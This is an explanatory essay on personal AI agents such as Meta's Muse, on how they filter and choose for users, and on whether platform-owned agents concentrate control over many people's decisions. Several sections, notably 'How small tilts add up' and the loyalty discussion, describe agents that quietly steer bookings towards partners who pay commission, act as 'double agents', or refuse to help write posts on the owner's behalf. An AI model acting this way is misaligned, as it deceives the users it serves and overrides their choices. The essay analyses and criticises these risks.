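# Personal AI agents that decide for many people: centralised decision-making and individual choice

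## What a personal AI agent is, and how many people's decisions can meet in one place

A personal AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for one person, such as buying a coat, booking a train or sending an email. A chatbot answers the user but leaves any action to them. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that a chatbot can help word an email, whereas an agent could read a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to reply and send the reply. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How can (A)I help?* defines the broader term "assistant" as any system that talks with its user in a human-like way and might also act for them.

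Using a personal AI agent involves delegation, which means letting the agent make a choice or take an action that the person would otherwise make or take. People have long left their bookings to secretaries and travel agents, but those helpers worked in thousands of separate offices and had their own habits and prejudices. One company can run personal agents for ten million people on a single model, and can change it for all of them overnight. Whether that would put many people's decisions in a few hands, and how that would affect individual choice, depends a good deal on which steps of an agent's work involve decisions.

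### From request to payment

A user who types "book me a hotel in Leeds under £120" has left out most of what an agent needs to make the booking. The user hasn't given a date, or said whether £120 is for one night or the whole stay, or where in Leeds the hotel should be. The agent can ask, look for the answer in what it has stored about the user, or fall back on a default, which is what it does when the user has given no instruction. Either someone at a company chose that default, or it came out of the model's training without anyone choosing it.

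The agent then has to look somewhere, such as a large booking site, a hotel chain's own system, or the first page of web search results. A guesthouse that takes bookings only by telephone is already excluded, and the user won't find out that it exists.

Suppose the agent's search returns sixty rooms. The user's price limit removes twenty-five. The user probably doesn't want to read thirty-five descriptions, so the agent also drops rooms with poor reviews, rooms a long bus ride away, and rooms whose listings give too little detail to judge. These rules are sensible, but the user never gave them, and a different agent might apply others.

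Two rooms are left, one at £112 with no refund and the other at £118 with free cancellation. Both meet the request, so the agent has to choose between them on some other basis. That could be the lower price, the order in which the site listed them, a preference the model learned in training, or an instruction from the agent's owner to favour hotels that pay commission. The user would probably be content with either room, so this choice is the easiest of the agent's decisions to steer. Across a million bookings, it moves a lot of money between hotels, though no single user has much reason to complain.

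At this point the agent probably stops and asks. In its launch announcement for Muse, the agent it released in September, Meta (2026) promises that Muse checks with the user before it makes a purchase or sends an email, and that it shows a complete record of what it has done. The check protects the user against a wrong charge, but it is weaker as a way of choosing a room. By the time the message arrives, fifty-nine rooms have been ruled out, twenty-five on the user's instructions and thirty-four on someone else's, and the user says yes or no to the one that is left. An agent that came back with three rooms and a reason for each would leave more of the choice with the user. The company that builds the agent decides which of these it does. The last step is payment, which Muse can make through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe that generates a single-use card number and keeps the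 real one hidden.

Traffic counts are consistent with agents doing most of their work before checkout. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 85% of agents' requests in October 2026 went to product and search pages and 1.9% to checkout, based on data from HUMAN Security, a vendor that protects websites against bots. A single purchase can take dozens of page requests, with only one or two at checkout, so the low checkout share does not mean that agents seldom buy. The share is much higher when counted by visit. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) reports that a quarter of agent sessions reached checkout in a study by Microsoft Clarity, a web-analytics service.

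### Whose hands the request passes through

Several organisations had a part in dropping those thirty-four rooms. The model developer trains the language model that reads the request and compares the options. The agent operator turns the model into a product by writing its standing instructions, choosing the tools and sites it can use, storing its memory and deciding when the agent asks the user. Meta does both jobs for Muse. Smaller operators often rent a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so customers of several rival agents may unknowingly have the same model sorting their hotels.

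An agent deals with a hotel's software through protocols, which are shared rules that let different companies' software work together. Akamai, whose servers sit between many websites and their visitors, supports several of them. The Model Context Protocol helps an agent discover what services and tools a site offers, Agent2Agent covers interactions between agents, and Agent Payments covers payments. Web Bot Auth lets a site verify whose agent is visiting by checking a signed credential. Protocols can influence which hotel an agent picks, because agents can compare only the information the format includes. For example, if a format for hotel offers had a field for price but none for step-free access, agents would sort hotels by price.

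A merchant decides whether to let an agent in, what to show it, and at what price. *Agentic AI* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Walmart encourages agents to visit, while Amazon blocks Muse.

Requests from people who have never met come together at each of these layers, but in different numbers and with different effects. A hotel in Leeds deals only with people who might stay there. An operator handles everything its users ask for, and it can rewrite the agent's standing instructions in an afternoon, even to change how the agent treats a single hotel chain. A developer whose model several operators rent reaches more people still, but its influence is usually less precise, because training shifts a model's general leanings more readily than its handling of one chain. A company that is both operator and developer has the operator's precise control and, in many cases, the developer's wider reach.

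### Three ways for choices to come together

"Centralised decision-making" can mean three things here, which are easily confused. One is concentrated control, where a few parties can set or change what many people's agents choose, whether or not they ever do so. A familiar example without AI is a phone maker deciding which search engine comes preset on every handset it makes.

Correlated choice means that many people's agents choose alike because they share a model, data or instructions, whether or not anyone intends it. People do this without agents when they all read the same sunny forecast and drive to the same beach. Coordinated choice means that one system deliberately fits many people's choices together, as when a wedding planner splits eighty guests among three hotels so that everybody gets a bed.

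Any of these can occur alone. An operator could have full power over the instructions of ten million agents and tell each one to follow its own user's tastes. Control would be concentrated, but the users would end up in thousands of different hotels and nothing would coordinate their stays. Alternatively, everyone could run an agent at home on their own copy of the same freely downloadable model. No company could alter those copies afterwards, but the agents might still all choose the same riverside hotel because the same training gave them the same leaning. Nobody would be in charge of the agents or coordinating their bookings, so the hotel could be full by nine in the morning.

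Coordination without concentrated control takes more arranging. Thirty members of a choir could agree on a rule for sharing out rooms, put it into a program that nobody can change without a vote of all thirty, and let the program place them according to who snores and who wants a bath. One system then fits their different choices together, and no small group controls the result. In a city, somebody has to run such a system, and whoever runs it can probably change it. So large-scale coordination is likely to bring concentrated control in practice, even though the two are distinct.

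*The ethics of advanced AI assistants* (Gabriel and Manzini, 2024) describes a case in which correlated choices do harm that coordination could prevent. Thousands of assistants try to book the same service at the same moment and may crash it. If they had coordinated, they could have looked for an arrangement that suited more of the people involved. Making it easy to change agents is a remedy for concentrated control, but it does little about correlated choice if the rival agents all run on one model.

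### Muse and its rivals

Consumer agents such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's browser Comet existed before Muse, but Muse brought such agents to a larger scale. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched it on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), people can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp and give it a name and an avatar. Muse runs on Meta's model Muse Spark. It opens a browser, fills in forms, books travel and negotiates, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It also makes unprompted suggestions. In Meta's example, Muse turns a recipe video that the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list.

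Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud that also holds the user's data and passwords. A second program on the machine, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and it asks the user when an action needs permission. Muse can use a stored password without reading it. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, calls the design "more considered than the usual launch-day assurances", which seems fair as far as data protection goes.

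However, it does not separate people's decisions. Ten million walled-off machines that run one model under one company's instructions will tend to rank hotels in much the same way, apart from differences due to what each has stored about its user, and the company can change them all with an update. Meta also announced a confidential version for later in 2026, which encrypts the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, so that Meta cannot read what is inside. The encryption would not by itself change who trains the model or writes its instructions.

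Muse is free for most uses, with subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Meta says that it shows no advertising in the product and keeps conversations away from its advertising systems. Constantin points out that until the confidential version ships, this is a policy the company can change, not a property of the system. Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps do. Subscriptions could supply that revenue without Meta steering purchases, but commissions from sellers would give Meta a stake in which seller gets the sale. Muse would then be a clear example of a platform agent, which is a personal agent owned and run by a company that has its own interest in what the user chooses.

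Muse gained users quickly. On 18 September, ten days after its launch, it overtook ChatGPT as the top free iPhone app in the United States, and it passed 2.5 million downloads within two weeks, according to Slashdot's *Meta's New 'Personal AI Agent' Muse Beats ChatGPT in Downloads* (2026), which relays a CNBC story. It still led the App Store on 22 September, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026). Downloads overstate use, however. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal Meta data showing that, some weeks after launch, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, Zuckerberg told analysts on a call covered by Veiga (2026) in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. About a quarter of them, or roughly 2.5 million people,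 used Muse on a given day. Meta's older apps together average 3.64 billion daily users, so Muse's daily users were still less than a thousandth of the audience Meta could offer it to.

Packer's list of agents that can act on a website includes OpenAI's Dots and three rivals, Anthropic's Claude Duet, Google's Gemini Task and xAI's Grok Bot. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* noted that most ChatGPT users could not try Dots at its launch. It reached Europe in early December, according to Qué!'s *ChatGPT Dots vs Grok* (2026).

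### Large shares of a small flow

In late September HUMAN Security reported that Muse made up an average of 72% of daily AI-agent requests, and reporters repeated the figure. HUMAN sells tools for managing agent traffic, and it counts only requests to its own customers' websites. It identifies agents by their behaviour, by how their software labels itself and, in some cases, through an arrangement with the site, according to the method note to its June data (HUMAN Security, 2026). The 72% is an average of daily shares over a period that HUMAN did not state. Because HUMAN counts requests rather than people or purchases, an agent that opens forty pages to find one hotel counts ten times as much as an agent that opens four.

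HUMAN found that Muse sent 59% of agent requests in October as a whole. Three OpenAI products sent another 30%, bringing the two companies' combined share to 89%. DataDome, another security vendor, put Muse's share of agentic browser requests in September at only 33%, but it had detected Muse for just the last nine days of that month. Orders are closer to decisions than page requests are. *Meta's Muse Took 51% of AI-Agent Shopping Orders Last Week* (Faisal, 2026) reports Forter Intelligence's finding that, in the week to 22 November, Muse placed 51% of the orders that came from AI shopping agents, Grok 24% and ChatGPT 22%. The vendors have different networks and report different shares for Muse, but in both HUMAN's October data and Forter's, two or three companies account for nearly all agent activity.

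Agents so far account for a very small part of web activity. Packer, whose firm also sells agent detection, found that agents made up 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors to client sites over 30 days, or about one in 300 excluding bots. The sample is a few dozen customers, most of whom probably signed up because they had trouble with bots. It also leaves out people who ask a chatbot to compare hotels and then make the booking themselves, which is a lighter kind of reliance on the same models. Agent traffic is growing fast. HUMAN saw 2.6 times as much in October as in September, and about eight times as much as in August.

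The market leader has also changed quickly. Muse did not exist in August, but by October it had taken the lead and Comet had fallen to 3.6% of requests. This suggests that no company has a secure hold on the market yet. But the company behind Muse was already one of the largest on the internet, with billions of people using its apps, so its success is poor evidence that small rivals could do the same.

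People hold broadly three views on where this leads. The first is that agents free people's attention and widen their choices, because they search further than a person has patience for and, in Zuckerberg's words, "free up time for the things you enjoy". The second is that platform agents will concentrate control, because the companies that own them stand to gain from what users choose and can steer millions of choices at once. The third is that handing over decisions weakens people even when the agent is perfectly loyal, because people who seldom choose get out of practice at forming their own aims and acting on them.

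## The view that agents free attention and widen choice

The case for personal agents starts from a shortage of attention. The economist Herbert Simon described this shortage in a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so a world rich in information is poor in attention, much as a world overrun with rabbits is short of lettuce. Most of the burden falls on the reader. Simon suggested that his friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it. Similarly, a booking site can add another thousand rooms at almost no cost to itself, but everyone who uses the site then has more to read or skip.

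Simon also said that a system saves attention only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". An agent that reads sixty hotel listings and suggests three rooms easily passes this test, but one that sends a page on each listing and then asks eleven questions fails, because the user still has to read about all sixty.

More choice can also be a burden in itself, as the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in "Is More Choice Better Than Less?" According to Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, he disputed the assumption that an extra option can't hurt because anyone who doesn't want it can ignore it, an assumption standard microeconomics relies on. One of the cases he discusses is prenatal testing. Once parents can learn before birth that a child will have Down's syndrome, and the law allows them to end the pregnancy, having the child becomes a decision. Ignoring the option is now a decision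 too, and other people may hold them responsible for it.

Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on "choice overload", and the average effect is close to zero, with harm mostly where the options are hard to compare or people don't yet know what they want. These results don't show that people generally have too many options. But the case for agents doesn't depend on that, because an agent can reduce the time a person spends choosing without removing any options.

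Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, points out that many people want to leave decisions about their health or retirement plans to an institution they trust, and might pay for the service. He regards insisting that they choose for themselves as a form of paternalism, because it overrides their decision not to choose.

Supporters of agents can therefore answer the complaint that delegation takes choice away. Choosing a delegate and setting its aims is itself a choice, and it can have a wider effect than the small choices it replaces. Someone who tells an agent to buy second-hand where possible, and never from a particular company, has made one decision that governs hundreds of purchases. The agent will probably follow it more consistently than the person would when rushed. However, this answer applies only to aims the person set. In the Leeds booking, the user's instructions ruled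 out twenty-five rooms, while other people's rules ruled out thirty-four.

Sunstein argues that whether to choose or delegate depends largely on how burdensome the decision is and how much harm a mistake would do. A companion paper, *Active Choosing or Default Rules* (2014), applies this to policy. It recommends that people choose for themselves where they understand the subject, their situations differ, and officials know too little to set a good default. It favours a default where the subject is complex and unfamiliar. Personal agents could change that balance, because an agent with a long record of one user's habits can apply a default tailored to that user. But when the subject is complex and unfamiliar, it is also hard for the user to notice that the agent has made a mistake.

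### Cheaper searching, comparing and bargaining

Economists call the effort of using a market a transaction cost. It includes finding prices, haggling, writing a contract and making sure the other side keeps to it. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents could do all of this very cheaply. They say people might use an agent either because it makes better decisions than someone who lacks the information or patience, or because it makes similar or even slightly worse decisions for far less effort. The second reason makes the case easier to defend, because an agent can be worth having even if it shops less well than its user.

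Phone contracts show how the savings could arise. Many customers choose a contract that doesn't fit the way they use their phones, and the phone companies profit from the mismatch. An agent with a customer's usage for the past year could calculate what it would have cost under every contract on offer. If enough customers used such agents, companies would earn less from mismatched contracts and have more reason to offer ones that suit people. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* adds switching phone carriers, asking an internet provider for a discount and checking that one's insurance covers enough to the chores an agent could handle. People can already do these things, but the money they expect to save may not be worth an evening on hold. An agent widens choice in practice by making these existing options easy enough to use.

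Agents also change bargaining. People often settle because they want to get on with their lives, and the other side knows it. An AI agent isn't under that pressure. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that starts negotiating for a summer rental about eighteen months ahead and keeps many conversations going at once. An AI agent could also draw on the experience of millions of other transactions to help someone who buys a house once a decade negotiate with a seller's agent who does a deal every week.

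Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, take up the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people can gain by sending a negotiator who wants the deal less than they do. A human representative with exactly the right degree of indifference is hard to find, but the designer of an AI agent can, in principle, set it. However, if both users tell their agents to hold out, the agents may walk away from a sale that both users wanted.

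Hadfield and Koh expect agents to bring markets closer to the textbook ideal, in which buyers know every price and can compare goods without effort. They also note that an agent's mistakes can leave its user with the wrong goods and can distort prices, since sellers respond to what agents buy, whatever the users wanted. Errors don't affect prices if each buyer is a small part of the market and the errors are independent and average out, as when one agent buys too much oat milk and another too little. But ten million agents that share a model could all lean towards the same brand, which would raise its price for everyone, including people who have never used an agent.

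Distorted choices don't always hurt buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which agents' systematic errors change how demand responds to price, and prices fall enough to leave consumers better off despite the errors. This result is theoretical, as is most of the economists' case so far. Shahidi and colleagues leave the overall effect open. They note that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences for the same goods, but it largely didn't. Sellers may find new ways to hide their prices from agents. A use of AI that helps one person can also cause problems when everyone adopts it. When AI makes tailored job applications almost effortless to write, employers receive so many that they struggle to pick out the right candidate.

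### Contesting decisions that institutions make

Somebody else makes many of the decisions that shape a person's life. Software may help a bank decide who gets a loan, or may sort job applicants or patients. Whitt (2025), in *Rise of the Knowmebots*, calls such systems "Institutional AIs" and notes that the people they assess often have no screen for interacting with them. Most AI policy tries to restrain the institutions. Whitt also wants to give individuals a personal agent that can question and contest decisions.

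Suppose a bank's software rejects a woman's loan application. Her agent could ask which figures counted against her, notice that one comes from a debt she paid off two years ago, and file an appeal the same morning. Without an agent, she might well give up while trying to get through the bank's automated phone menus. Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* describes a similar service for shoppers, in which an agent pursues a complaint with a business until the customer is satisfied, and agents might also organise customers to act together.

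The effort of filling in forms can also keep people from getting benefits they are entitled to. Bioethics Today's *Autonomy by Default* gives the example of free school meals in the United States. Poor children have a legal right to them, but many go without where parents have to sign up. The article recommends automatic registration. Where a government hasn't introduced it, an agent could partly make up for this by finding the form and filling it in for the family.

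This part of the case probably best supports the claim that agents widen choice. An agent that picks a hotel replaces something the user could have done, whereas one that appeals against a lender's decision may do something the user would never have attempted. But the benefit depends on the institution responding. Whitt acknowledges that people have no standard way to connect their own agent to a bank's or a government's system, and proposes technical standards and legal rights to create one. A hotel has a commercial reason to let agents connect, but a lender that has just refused a customer has much less reason to do so, especially if the number of appeals rises from dozens to thousands.

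Whitt's second condition is loyalty. An agent needs both the ability to act and a relationship with the user that entitles it to represent them. Without that relationship, it may become a "double agent", working for someone else while appearing to work for its user. Whitt and Consumer Reports both look to a duty of loyalty, a legal duty to act in the interest of the person represented, like the one some financial advisers have. So even these two advocates make no promise about platform agents as companies now sell them.

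### A week of small purchases

A simple example can compare Sunstein's two costs, of deciding and of error. Suppose someone makes twenty small purchases a week, such as batteries and cat food, and spends six minutes on each, or two hours in total. An agent could make all of them, but it gets one in ten wrong, and each error costs £5. The two errors a week cost £10, so using the agent is worthwhile for anyone who values their time at more than £5 an hour.

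The user could also check the agent's choices. If checking takes two minutes a purchase and catches half the errors, it saves £5 a week and takes forty minutes. That works out at £7.50 an hour, so a user who values their time at more than that is better off not checking.

| Way of shopping | Time a week | Cost of errors | Total if an hour is worth £3 | Total if an hour is worth £6 | Total if an hour is worth £15 |
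|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do it all oneself | 2 hours | £0 | £6 | £12 | £30 |
| Delegate and check | 40 minutes | £5 | £7 | £9 | £15 |
| Delegate without checking | none | £10 | £10 | £10 | £10 |

Delegating and checking every purchase is the best policy only for people who value an hour of their time at between £3.75 and £7.50. Those who value it at less do better to shop for themselves, and those who value it at more do better to let the agent buy without checking. The figures are invented, and they favour shopping for oneself because they assume that people never make mistakes. If the person also got one purchase in twenty wrong, shopping for oneself would cost as much in errors as delegating and checking and take three times as long, so delegating and checking would be better at any value of time.

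All of this supports the view that agents free attention. Even a rather careless agent can be well worth having, and a user who approves its purchases without checking them may be using their time well. The calculation also shows why Simon's test matters. Even with time valued at £15 an hour, an agent that needed two minutes of attention for every purchase would use £10 worth of this user's time each week to prevent £5 of errors.

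But by the same calculation, someone who values an hour at £15 gains from checking the agent only when its errors cost more than £20 a week. Losses could therefore double from £10 a week before checking became worthwhile, and a user who isn't checking may not notice. The calculation is the same whether the extra £10 is lost through the agent's clumsiness or because its operator steers purchases towards sellers who pay it commission.

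Selective checking deals with part of this. If a user's time is worth £15 an hour, a two-minute check costs 50p. It has a one-in-twenty chance of catching an error, so it is worth checking any purchase where a mistake would cost more than £10. The user can let the agent buy cat food unchecked but should check a non-refundable flight. Hadfield and Koh treat it as a design choice when an agent should fill a gap itself and when it should defer to its user, and a rule of this kind would be one way to make that choice. The rule does little about steering, because a loss of 50p on each of a thousand small purchases would never trigger a check. The calculation also leaves out any pleasure in shopping and anything that people learn by choosing for themselves.

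### How well an agent has to know its user

Even a loyal agent works from an imperfect picture of what its user wants. In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, Liang (2025) mathematically models the trade-off between a wide search by a poor AI copy of a person and a narrow search by the person. The main example is dating. Each trait, such as punctuality or sense of humour, is one dimension of a space, and each person is a point in it. The user is at the centre, everyone else is at a random point within a distance of 1, and the closest person is the best match.

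A user who searches in person meets a few people, sees their traits without error and picks the closest match. On an AI platform, a clone stands in for each person, with a random error on every trait. The platform finds the pair of clones that match most closely, but the user ends up with the real person behind the clone, who may be a much worse match.

With a single trait, the best of *m* people met in person lies at an average distance of 1/(*m* + 1). If the clones' errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, seventeen meetings produce a closer match on average than a platform with an infinite number of candidates. A large enough platform can always find a clone that matches perfectly, but the person behind it still differs from the clone, and adding candidates doesn't reduce that difference. Even so, most people would probably welcome the platform, because seventeen first dates take a lot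 of time.

Liang then ran simulations comparing a platform of 10,000 candidates with two meetings in person. With ten traits, the platform's average distance was 0.37, against 0.87 for the meetings (lower is better). With a hundred traits, the platform was only slightly better, at 0.982 against 0.985. With 150, the meetings were slightly better, at 0.9902 against the platform's 0.9903. Liang also proves that, with enough traits, two meetings beat a platform of any size.

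The proof finds only a tiny difference between the two methods. At 150 traits, a stranger picked at random lies at an average distance of 0.993, so neither method achieves much. With that many traits, almost everybody is about equally far from the user. There is hardly a good match to find, and the clones' errors are much larger than the small differences that remain. Someone who let the platform choose instead of having two meetings would lose almost nothing and save two evenings. The model therefore gives a reason to expect little from agents in such cases, but hardly any reason to think that they make things worse.

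How far this limits agents depends on how many things a person cares about in a choice. Shahidi and colleagues contrast selling a house with buying one. The seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while the buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout, the age of the building and many other things. Buying train tickets or printer ink is closer to the seller's problem, and choosing a therapist is closer to the buyer's. As a compromise, a buyer could visit only the houses that the agent shortlists. Liang suspects that this adds little when there are very many traits, but the ten-trait result suggests that it could help a great deal when there are few.

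Several of Liang's assumptions put the agent at a disadvantage. Every trait counts equally, no trait helps to predict another, and people judge each other perfectly at a first meeting. Better agents would also change the result. A bigger pool helps only up to a point, but the distance to the match shrinks towards zero as the clones' errors do. However, the platform more often picks people with more accurate clones, although they are no better as matches on average. Similarly, an agent could favour a chain hotel that publishes every detail over a guesthouse that provides only two photographs and a phone number.

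### Where the saved time goes

Saving people time does little for them if they spend it on something they don't value. The best evidence so far on how people use the time they save concerns chatbots. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) used records of browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Households that took up ChatGPT may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as a recent job loss, so the study looked at what each household had browsed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that had spent more time on sites whose work a chatbot can do were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later, and the study used that difference to estimate the effect of adoption.

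Blank and colleagues found that adopting ChatGPT raised the leisure share of browsing time by about 30 percentage points. People used ChatGPT mainly around productive tasks, such as studying and looking for work, but the time they spent on those tasks stayed the same. Blank and colleagues conclude that people became roughly twice as efficient at the tasks and that the time saved went to leisure.

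That account doesn't explain where the extra leisure time came from. If productive browsing took as long as before, the time must have come from something else, presumably in large part from activities the data leave out, such as phone use and everything people do offline. The doubling of efficiency is an estimate from a model of how households divide their time, because the researchers couldn't see how much work people got done. The finding is consistent with the claim that AI gives people time back, but doesn't establish it.

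It is harder still to tell whether people value the extra leisure. Blank and colleagues follow the usual economic reasoning and count it as a gain because people chose it. But the records can't be used to tell a film that the whole family enjoyed from two hours of scrolling that somebody regretted. Many leisure sites make money by holding attention, so they may take up the time that an agent frees and leave people with the shortage of attention that Simon described. Meta, for example, sells a time-saving agent and also owns Instagram, where people may spend the time they save.

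Time saved at work may not go to leisure. Blank and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Jiang and colleagues that workers in jobs more exposed to generative AI work longer hours. Personal agents mostly take over chores at home, where people have more say over what they do next, so the household result is probably the better guide to their effects. The household benefits are uneven, however, because younger and richer households took up ChatGPT faster than older and poorer ones, and the gap was still widening at the end of 2024. If agents follow the same pattern, many of the families who would gain most from help with a benefits form will be among the last to get it.

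## The view that platform-owned agents will concentrate control

Most people will probably get their personal agent from a company that also earns money from sellers or advertisers, though people who argue for personal agents mostly assume that the agents will work for their users, if sometimes clumsily. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that agents from such companies would give a few companies more power over people's choices than search engines and social media already have.

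Kapoor and colleagues start from platforms, businesses that stand between users and the products, services or people they want to reach. They ask three questions about any intermediary: whether it represents one side or moves between both, whose interests it serves, and how much it controls what the two sides can do. A lawyer represents one client, while a matchmaker deals with both families and may care mostly about the fee. A telephone line carries whatever people say, but Amazon decides which sellers a shopper sees and how they must describe their goods. They argue that today's platforms move between both sides, serve their own interests and set the terms for everyone else. An agent owned by a platform would do the same, and could also act on the user's behalf.

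### Who supplies the agents, and what they see

Platforms start with an advantage because they already have users, and they can improve their agents by watching how those users get things done online. People also find it convenient to take an agent from a company they know. Muse, for example, is available inside WhatsApp. Platforms have spent billions on AI models and want a return, and they can buy or undercut a small rival. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) notes a related worry in reports from the OECD, the US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission, that companies active at several levels of the AI business will favour their own products.

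The argument doesn't depend on Meta or Google winning. Kapoor and colleagues also count agents from newer companies, such as OpenAI and xAI, that want to become platforms themselves. If one of these displaced Google, different people would control much the same system. Turnover among agents, such as Muse overtaking older ones in web traffic within weeks of its launch, is therefore weak evidence against the argument.

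An agent can also learn far more about its user than earlier services could. Search engines record what people type, and social media feeds record what they linger over. A platform can use these records to predict how millions of people will behave on average, but it knows little about any one of them, and hardly anyone clicks on a targeted advertisement. An agent that handles a woman's email, calendar and shopping may learn that her sister is getting married in May, that she is short of money until payday and that she hates making phone calls. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to what a close friend knows. The platform that owns the agent could use this knowledge to make her an offer on an evening when she is too tired to compare prices.

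Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* that each platform knows only what happens inside its own app, and that moving data about the rest of a person's life into a company's cloud would cost too much and expose too much. That argument is weaker now that millions of people have signed up for Muse, which keeps its users' data and passwords in Meta's cloud.

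The same knowledge makes an agent hard to leave. After three years it has details such as which airline its user refuses to fly with and which cousin is allergic to nuts. A rival would start without them, so it would serve the user worse at first even if it ran on a better model. Platforms could make switching harder still by designing their agents to work best with one another.

Users would also lose some of their ways around the platforms. A guest who liked an Airbnb flat can arrange a second stay directly with the owner, and a shopper can read reviews on another site. Both take effort, and people who use an agent to save effort will do them less often. The agent could then favour its owner's products, or sellers who advertise with the owner or share revenue with it.

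Events so far support the claim about who supplies agents. The claim that companies will exploit their detailed knowledge of users is a prediction. Whether they do depends on how they make money and what they would lose if users found out.

### How small tilts add up

A company can steer purchases without recommending a bad product. Zhang and colleagues point to decisions that users rarely see, such as which options the agent considers, which it drops, which provider it uses by default and how it settles a conflict between two of the user's wishes. The agent can favour the company's interests in each of these decisions in a way that looks reasonable, and these small biases add up over a task with many steps.

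Suppose the platform that owns an agent has a partnership with a large travel company, and the agent has a 10% chance of tilting each decision towards that partner. Booking a weekend away takes five decisions: where to search, which hotels to keep, which one to recommend, whether to add cancellation cover and how to pay. The agent might search the partner's site first because it loads quickly, or drop a guesthouse because its listing has few photographs. If the decisions are independent, the chance that none is tilted is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so about 41% of bookings contain at least one tilted decision.

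The 41% assumes that the steps are independent, in which case four in five of the affected bookings contain just one tilt. If the agent instead tilted every step of the same 10% of bookings, only that 10% would be affected, with five tilts in each. If no booking contained more than one tilt, 50% would be affected. The average is half a tilt per booking in all three cases, but tilts are harder to notice when they are spread out.

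A tilt doesn't always change the result, because an agent that searches the partner's site first may still find a cheaper room elsewhere. But a tilt at the search stage can matter more than any later one, because the agent can't pick a guesthouse that its search left out, however fairly it compares the rest. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market in which platforms and sellers learn to exploit the biases of an AI shopping agent. The simulation covers only the choice among products the agent can see, so it may understate a platform's influence.

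Users can hardly detect any of this. Someone who searches Amazon themselves can see which listings carry a "sponsored" label and scroll past them. As Manchon (2026) notes in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, someone who sends an agent gets a short list and a sentence of explanation, and doesn't see what the agent dropped. Many users would have to compare results to find a pattern. Manchon describes a test in which 437 volunteers shopped for the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one supermarket in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs came up at four different prices between $3.99 and $4.79. Only the seller could see all four, because each shopper saw a single plausible price. Instacart said that its price tests were limited and randomised and used no personal data, and it ended them within two weeks of the report.

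It can be just as hard to find out who inside the company is responsible. Manchon uses the term "functional innocence" for the way responsibility disappears along a chain of individually defensible decisions. In the booking example, the engineer who set the search order wanted speed, and the one who wrote the rule about photographs wanted better listings.

The cost to any one user may be small. If half of bookings are tilted and each tilt costs the user £2, someone who books two trips a year loses an average of £2 a year. That person would be sensible to keep a free agent rather than pay £15 a month for one without the tilt. But ten million such users would have ten million bookings a year tilted towards the same travel company, and the guesthouse owners who lose those bookings would have no say in which agent the users choose.

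### Power over a default that nobody abuses

Even if the owner never deliberately steers anyone, it still controls what ten million agents do. Kapoor and colleagues argue that two parties who depend on a self-interested go-between to deal with each other are subject to its "arbitrary power". Political philosophers have long argued similarly that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time.

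Power over a default has effects even when the default is well meant. Suppose that, when a user gives no instruction, the agent chooses free cancellation over a lower price. The rule is sensible and wasn't written to favour anyone, but it moves bookings from small guesthouses, which can't easily afford late cancellations, to chains that can. Because the company that owns the agent could make further decisions that affect them, a chain that notices the shift has a reason to court the company, and a guesthouse owner may hesitate to criticise it in public.

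A company that promises not to use its control over an agent still has that control. Constantin pointed out that Meta could drop its policy of keeping Muse conversations away from advertising. A new chief executive or a bad financial year might be enough to make it do so.

Evidence that an owner has control also differs from evidence that the owner is using it. A test of thousands of bookings can show whether an owner is steering them now, but not how quickly the owner could start or whether anyone would notice. Judging that requires knowing who can rewrite the agent's instructions, whom they must tell when they do, and how easily users could leave.

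Companies commonly have the power to steer their customers' choices, and this is often harmless. A supermarket can move any product to the bottom shelf, but few shoppers worry about this because there is usually another supermarket nearby. Similarly, whether a platform's power over an agent's defaults matters depends a good deal on whether users can switch to another agent.

### From markets to politics

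Agents that choose what people read could influence their beliefs as well as their purchases. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that an agent's owner could use it to enforce rules in advance. Social media companies today usually remove a post after it is written, whereas an agent could refuse to help write it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe more generally how economic power turns into political and cultural power. One of their examples is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps even more because they need people's work. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can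 more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, other governments could end up in the same position.

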